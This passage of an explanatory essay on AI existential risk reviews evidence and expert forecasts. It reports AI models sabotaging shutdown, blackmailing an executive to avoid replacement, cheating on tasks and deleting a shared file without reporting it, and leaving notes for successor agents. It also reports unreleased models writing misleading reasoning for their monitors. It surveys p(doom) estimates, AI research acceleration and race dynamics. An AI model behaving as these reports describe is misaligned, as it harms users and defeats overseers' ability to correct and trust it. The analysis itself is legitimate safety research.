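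Palisade tested resistance to shutdown in the same year. Models worked through a series of maths problems after a warning that the computer would shut down before they finished. The model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Most of the resistance therefore came from unclear priorities, with the model putting the maths first, though unclear priorities explain the seven remaining cases less well. The results are consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will resist shutdown for the sake of its task.

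In the best-known experiment of this kind, in June 2025, Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. The models learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

The setting was contrived, as critics said. The researchers had closed off gentler options and left the affair in plain view, so a model trained on fiction might have continued the story in the obvious way. But in a version that required Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. One would expect the reverse if it had only been playing along with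 a story. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise them as tests.

The July incident weakens the objection that the experiments were contrived, because nobody designed ExploitGym to provoke an attack on a real company. The setting was still unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, lowered their safeguards and unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. The experiments and the incident show what current models can do under pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

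### How often do models cheat?

In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading AI models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute counted it as cheating if a model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. It used another AI model to find the cases and treats its counts as minimums because that model can miss some.

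The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test for cheating on more ordinary work, which 20 models have taken. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

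| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer could look for the first model's specific fault, but the second might cheat on any task. The rate also counts harmless and destructive shortcuts equally. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models may be partly luck, but the gap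 between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for luck to explain.

The gap between the leading models is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that present training methods do not make cheating inevitable. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. Reducing cheating may also prevent worse behaviour. Faisal cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

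Even a cheating rate of 0.8% would give a 55% chance that at least one of 100 runs involved cheating, if the rate held in real work and the runs were independent. Vaid's experiments show that runs are not independent when agents can see each other's work.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake. The absence of small cheats does not show that a model is safe in those settings. MIRI's objection to testing applies here, since 25 everyday scenarios contain no chance to seize power.

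Higher capability also makes the test less reliable. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually detect cheating through human inspection or AI judges, and that both can fail. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, but a more capable model might find other loopholes. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less, cheat more subtly, or recognise tests more often. For today's models the first explanation is probably the main one, since many agents still write their plans to cheat openly in their reasoning. Carlsmith worried that this would change without anyone noticing.

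A low cheating rate also does not mean that a model is safe in other ways. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

### Has any system shown a lasting goal?

No agent in these incidents and experiments set out to displace humanity or sought power for some purpose beyond its task. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's wider review of agents at the leading companies in spring 2026 also found no sign that the agents were pursuing long-term power. In July, the agents talked mostly about scores. When Hugging Face cut them off, one found that its access had expired and wrote that it would wait.

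This absence is evidence that the agents had no larger plans, since agents that wrote down plans to fake their own records would probably have written down larger ones too. Their goal resembles Gallow's errand for milk more than the endless digits of π, because passing the test would have completed it.

But short tasks may hide how an agent would behave over a longer period. Companies start most agents for a single job and shut them down afterwards, so the agents have little chance to pursue a lasting goal. In July some agents got round that limit by leaving notes for their successors. One passed its research to a new agent that had the same task and far more time left, and the new agent then organised hundreds of others. The project continued after the agent that began it had ended, though its aim was still to pass a test.

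The evidence therefore gives good support to a weak version of MIRI's third premise, that present training produces systems that pursue unintended aims, sometimes at other people's expense. It gives much less support to the strong version, that those aims would lead a superintelligence to get rid of people. For that to happen, the aims would have to become open-ended as capability grows, and outsiders have hardly seen the models that would provide the best evidence of whether this is happening.

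### Testimony about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. None of the models is yet a superintelligence.

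OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Named researchers had said similar things in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks said that employees' concern increases with seniority, and that researchers can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

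Testimony like this is most useful when it describes something outsiders cannot see, such as a model's misleading reasoning. But employees have no special knowledge of what will happen by the end of the decade, so Coxon's forecast needs as much support as anyone else's. Mills's sources also gave no failure rates or test designs that readers could check, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

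Talk of frighteningly powerful models can make a company look impressive, which is why Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". But employees who hold shares would lose money if their employer stopped releasing models, so their warnings are more credible than the same words in an advertisement.

Documents can partly check the employees' account. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) describes a company report from August that disclosed an unreleased model, which staff used heavily for coding and other work. According to the report, the model was a noticeable improvement, but a smaller step than the one earlier in the year. This confirms that the company held back a stronger model, but not that anyone had lost control of it. The two accounts are three months apart, so the employees may have been describing newer models. Investigators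 with the kind of access METR had after the July attack could find out.

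## How likely do experts think the catastrophe is?

Alarm about AI has spread beyond company employees like Coxon. In early November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Their support for that policy doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want to slow development, and so might one who worries only about jobs. The figure also combines people who want companies to take longer over each model with people who want them to stop building new ones.

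### Surveys that asked for a probability

The best-known estimates come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

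About 68% of these researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The answers also depended on the wording. When AI Impacts asked some researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Since a change in wording doubled the median, the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

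Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that some of the questions take human-level AI for granted, and that a preoccupation with extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The first objection affects how to interpret the answers, while the second is about priorities and could be right even if the 5% figure were correct.

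By contrast, a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests that most are not concerned about an existential threat, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% over a century and not worry about it, much as many drivers accept a small risk of dying on the road.

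People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders published answers from 59 of them in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x risk*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts to judge 24 risks from AI over a much shorter period, 2025 to 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. For the worst risks, such as AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, the chance was about one in five. A catastrophe here might kill millions of people, which is far short of extinction.

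These figures are hard to believe together. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under several of them, so the combined chance would be lower. People may also give higher probabilities when they consider dangers one at a time.

### Skilled forecasters

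In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts alone, then tried to persuade one another in teams.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups thought a smaller AI catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, was much more likely. The experts' median for this was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

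Months of argument did little to close the gap. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The lack of movement suggests that they did not disagree only because one side lacked facts that the other had.

### The statements of September 2026

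On 8 September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Coxon's charge that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon's complaint was that their safety work is inadequate under competitive pressure, not that it is fake. The reason Coxon gave was that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped.

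In his reply, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the same week. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and adds that "most people could die". This conditional forecast doesn't include a probability that anyone will build superintelligence that way. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports a less conditional statement from Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose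 control of AI for good, with disastrous results.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, as quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. That could mean people are dead or enslaved, but it could also mean they are living through a major war or the release of a biological weapon.

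These people know the technology well and are candid about what their companies have not solved. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence than his 10% estimate, because his job gives him knowledge of Anthropic's plans but not of what will happen over the next ten years.

### What the public thinks

Public polls measure something else, since few respondents have studied the question. They matter because voters influence what governments do.

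The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, days after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who give such warnings are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

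Forty-eight percent preferred to pause development, and 31% preferred to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 27% said the pace was about right. Support for slowing down looks solid across these polls, while support for stopping seems to depend more on which choices the pollster offers.

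The words "almost certain" are hard to turn into a probability, and asking people for a number doesn't solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was. Those who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Others first saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "one in so many", and their typical answer was below one in a million. Most people have no fixed probability of extinction in mind, so their answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

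### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Reporters often put all the experts' figures on one scale and call it "p(doom)", the probability of doom. They answer different questions.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
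| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | 1 year | Maybe 20% |

Some of the estimates cover only extinction, and others include disempowerment, which people could survive. Someone who expects machines to disempower people gradually but leave them alive could consistently answer 30% in the AI Impacts survey and 1% in the tournament. None of the estimates covers the loss of human essence while people stay alive and formally in charge, which is also part of the threat claim.

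The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the yearly risk were constant, Hubinger's 10% per decade would come to 65% over a century, and the AI researchers' 5% per century would come to about 0.5% per decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's figure. But the risk probably isn't constant. Most people who worry about ASI expect the danger to be greatest around the time it arrives, so someone who expects ASI in 2030 may give nearly the same figure for ten years as for a hundred.

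Forecasters can also give the same estimate while disagreeing about how likely ASI is to be built. The chance of a catastrophe caused by ASI is the chance that somebody builds ASI multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. One forecaster might think ASI has a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of being disastrous if it does. Another might be sure it will arrive and give a 10% chance of disaster. Both would answer 10%, but if they learned that a company had built an ASI, the first would raise their estimate to 50% and the second would stay at 10%.

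Forecasts of AI risk can depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the 2026 panel of experts and superforecasters reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Without that assumption, the median forecaster expected the number of authoritarian countries among the largest economies to stay about the same.

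Forecasters may also make different assumptions about how people will respond. MIRI puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% if governments do not intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that one person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent the disaster, and another because they think it could but won't. They fear that readers will mistake the second view for the first and give up on a problem that people could solve.

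Finally, the median and the mean can be far apart. Suppose ten researchers give these answers:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 80%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 14.4%. The AI Impacts survey had the same median and mean. If the most worried researcher changed 80% to 20%, the mean would fall to 8.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

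Journalists can therefore report the same ten answers as "5%" or "14%", or write that four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who considers all ten equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to act on, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried researcher is correct.

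### What the experts disagree about

Experts would still differ widely even if they all answered the same question. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they were incompatible.

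Existential risk was the most polarised subject. In 82% of 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments, the two conclusions were incompatible, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Their disputes over extinction came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting advantage. If an AI tries to manipulate people, he expects their own AI assistants to block it, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy answers that permanent safety would require extremely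 complex software to run for a century or more without a fault, and that there is no second chance after extinction.

They therefore disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant to both questions but doesn't settle either. The agents got past OpenAI's defences, which is a reason not to be too confident in countermeasures, but people did recover.

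The debate about relationships is different because no experiment could resolve it. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, says that it reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what people want when they seek company. If Koçak and colleagues are right, more evidence could eventually reduce disagreement about whether an ASI would kill everyone, but would help much less with whether it would replace something essential to being human.

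The study is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people may argue in public for reasons other than the ones that convinced them. In 76% of cases, the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Few successionists would share LeCun and Yampolskiy's view that extinction is unacceptable, so values do divide some participants in the wider debate.

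### Who answers?

A survey with a response rate of 15% may mislead if worried people are keener to take part. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* found that about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In a comment on the paper, Christiano considered how large the effect might be if worried researchers were, for example, three times as likely to reply as the others.

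Suppose that 200 of 1,100 researchers are worried, meaning they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the other 900 reply to a survey, there will be 60 worried respondents and 90 others. The worried will then make up 40% of respondents, although they are only 18% of all the researchers. Even under the rather strong assumption that worried researchers are three times as likely to reply, nearly one researcher in five would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

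Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about differences such as where people work, but the people who replied could still have been more or less worried than those who didn't, whose views are unknown.

Selection matters more among the safety leaders. One commenter complained of an "echo chamber" in which the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, recommend memos by prominent members of the group, and then poll the invitees. People also tend to enter AI safety because they already think the risk is high, so the median of 25% partly reflects who chose the job. Selection can also lower estimates, because a scientist who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it, which would leave the optimists to publish at AI conferences and answer AI Impacts'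 questions.

News coverage also favors experts who expect catastrophe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts who warned that AI could kill everyone soon. A researcher who puts the chance at 0.1% is unlikely to start an online thread about it, and few newspapers would report the thread if they did.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody could build a similar record for predictions of human extinction. An expert may understand AI very well and still be unable to tell a 2% risk from a 20% risk, because they have never received feedback on similar guesses.

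Superforecasters earned their record on questions like elections and prices, for which there are many past cases to learn from. Their record on AI is poor so far. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance and the experts about 9%. That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence that little will change, but a weaker reason to accept the experts' 3% for extinction, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting what it will do to people. The institute found no link in the tournament between accuracy on early questions and estimates of existential risk.

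The estimates still rule out some positions. Experts do not agree that AI will probably kill everyone, since most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance at 10% or less, but more than a fringe takes the possibility seriously. For some decisions the exact figure matters little. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, if taken literally, means an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a world of eight billion people, which would justify spending a great deal on safety research. It is harder to say whether it would justify halting a technology that might also cure diseases, and for that decision the difference between 0.38% and 25% matters.

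## Why should alignment happen now rather than later?

Supporters of aligning AI now argue that a failure with ASI may be irreversible, that a technology gets harder to change as it spreads, that AI is speeding up AI research, and that developers who stop to be careful fall behind their competitors. They need these arguments because someone can expect a catastrophe and still think that alignment should wait. A town that expects a flood in fifty years might do better to save its money and build the dam later, with better engineers.

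### A failure that allows no second attempt

Engineers usually learn from disasters, but they couldn't correct their mistakes if an ASI killed everyone or permanently took control. MIRI therefore wants alignment solved before the first ASI exists.

People could not leave alignment to the ASI either, since relying on its help means already trusting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the view that most other problems ASI would bring can wait, because an aligned superintelligence could help solve them. Weaker AI systems, which people can check more easily, could still do some of the alignment work.

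This argument sets a deadline for alignment but not a starting date. Suppose ASI arrives in ten years. If alignment takes fifteen years, people should have started five years ago, and if it takes two, they could start in eight. Nobody knows when ASI will arrive or how long alignment will take. This uncertainty favours an early start, because starting too late could lead to existential catastrophe, while starting too early would waste only some money and effort. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence also suggests that a lot of work remains.

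The argument is weaker if Carlsmith is right that less capable systems will fail first, in ways people can correct. It also doesn't apply to most digital technology. For example, if a video site's recommendations make teenagers miserable, the company can change them next month.

### Steering a technology before people depend on it

A company may be able to change a harmful product but find it too expensive to do so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members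 could not have foreseen suburbs where people cannot buy food without driving, and once such suburbs existed, no government could easily undo them.

The same could happen with AI, for example if hospitals no longer employed enough doctors who could work without it. Collingridge's argument therefore applies to ordinary digital technology as well as ASI.

But the dilemma also gives a reason to wait, because people who act early have little information. A commission on AI in 2012 might have written careful rules for chess programs and none for chatbots. Early rules can also be hard to change. If a government wrote one list of human values into law, companies would build their products around it, and the next generation might be stuck with it.

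Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can still correct easily after discovering a mistake, rather than to get better at prediction. A hospital could keep training some doctors without AI, for example, and a tax office could avoid depending on a single supplier. Such precautions make sense now because they don't require anyone to know what will go wrong. They offer much less protection against an ASI that could prevent people from correcting it. Developers would have to get the design of such a system right in advance, and Collingridge thought people were bad at that.

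### How fast is AI research speeding up?

Both arguments are more pressing if less time is left, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on how much remains. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

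The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

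Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

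Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

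The company's statement is therefore partly a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

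Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers for capability to grow twice as fast. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the rate of algorithmic progress, because √9 = 3. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

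A large increase in researchers' speed has thus produced a much smaller increase in progress, which partly supports Thorstad's point about diminishing returns. But the acceleration could compound. If ASI was ten years away at the old pace, it is about nine years away at 1.1 times that pace, a little over five at 1.9 times, and about three and a half at 2.9 times. If the pace was twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, ASI would arrive after two and a half years. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration puts superintelligence less than a year away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes that possibility seriously but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

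Progress in AI capability could outpace the work meant to make it safe. If AI sped up alignment research as much as capability research, researchers could do ten years of alignment work in five. But METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which many alignment questions lack. Software can check whether code runs, but it cannot yet check whether a model would behave well if it had the power to do otherwise. Parliaments and courts will not work twice as fast either.

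### Did forecasters expect this?

People have tended to think they had more time than they did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

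| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
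| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but Todd's forecasts for both tests were still far off. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether that would last, so Todd set many forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Another reason was that Todd misjudged how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

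These misses are not independent, because one wrong guess about the trend would produce most of them. Forecasters underestimated what AI can do, but not how quickly it would change society: they correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Still, a research programme that aimed to finish just before the expected arrival of some capability would often have finished too late.

### Why would a careful developer hurry?

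A company with doubts about its new model could hold it back for six months of safety work, but a rival might overtake it in that time. Coxon made this complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI when leaving Anthropic.

Two hypothetical companies are equally close to ASI. If either launches at once, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and six months of safety work would cut that to 5%. A company gains 100 points if it is first and no catastrophe follows. If both companies do the same thing, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows one company's average result, depending on how many points it would lose in a catastrophe.

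| What the companies do | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| It launches while its rival waits | 60 | 20 |
| Both launch | 20 | −20 |
| It waits while its rival launches | −20 | −60 |

In the middle column, launching is better whatever the rival does, so both companies launch and get 20 points, although they would get 42.5 if both waited. In the right-hand column, a company prefers to wait if it can trust its rival to wait, but launches otherwise. A race can therefore happen even when both sides would rather slow down.

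*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies a similar problem between states and shows that a joint halt to ASI development can serve a state's own interest. Critics of such proposals reply that each state would still be tempted to defect. They point to the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a plan for ASI with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public call for a ban in October 2025.

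Safety work puts companies at the least disadvantage when they do it before the last stage of a race. If the two companies had already done their six months of work, neither would have to choose between being careful and being first. However, some alignment work can also speed up the race by making products better. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways, but it also sells better.

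### What is better left until later

Early safety work can also be a waste, partly because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spent ten years making a certain kind of AI safe might find that nobody builds that kind, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools have made the problem easy to solve. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

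Ord also gave reasons to do some things early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and so does training, because people can use their new skills for longer. Early work can also increase the amount of later work. An hour spent recruiting researchers might lead to a hundred hours of research. Some research has to happen in sequence. If six experiments each take a year and each depends on the result of the one before, adding more teams won't finish them sooner. Ord was least sure about this last reason, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

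In 2014 Ord therefore recommended about ten years of groundwork, such as recruiting people and working out what matters most, with more specialised research in the decades after. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord's ten years ended in 2024, and researchers can now study agents that may be direct precursors of an ASI. The objection from nearsightedness is much weaker than it was, though much of today's work could still be wasted if ASI comes from a very different design.

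Nobody knows when ASI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should accept this uncertainty and plan a mix of work that suits it. For example, some researchers might prepare for ASI in three years, while others train students who will be able to contribute only if it takes twenty.

The prospect of better tools can be a reason to delay safety research even when the danger is close, but it is not sufficient on its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early and a late pause in development, during which a company moves computing power to safety research. Waiting leaves people unprotected against earlier systems. In the paper's main example, the late pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date.

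### Bostrom's case for an early launch

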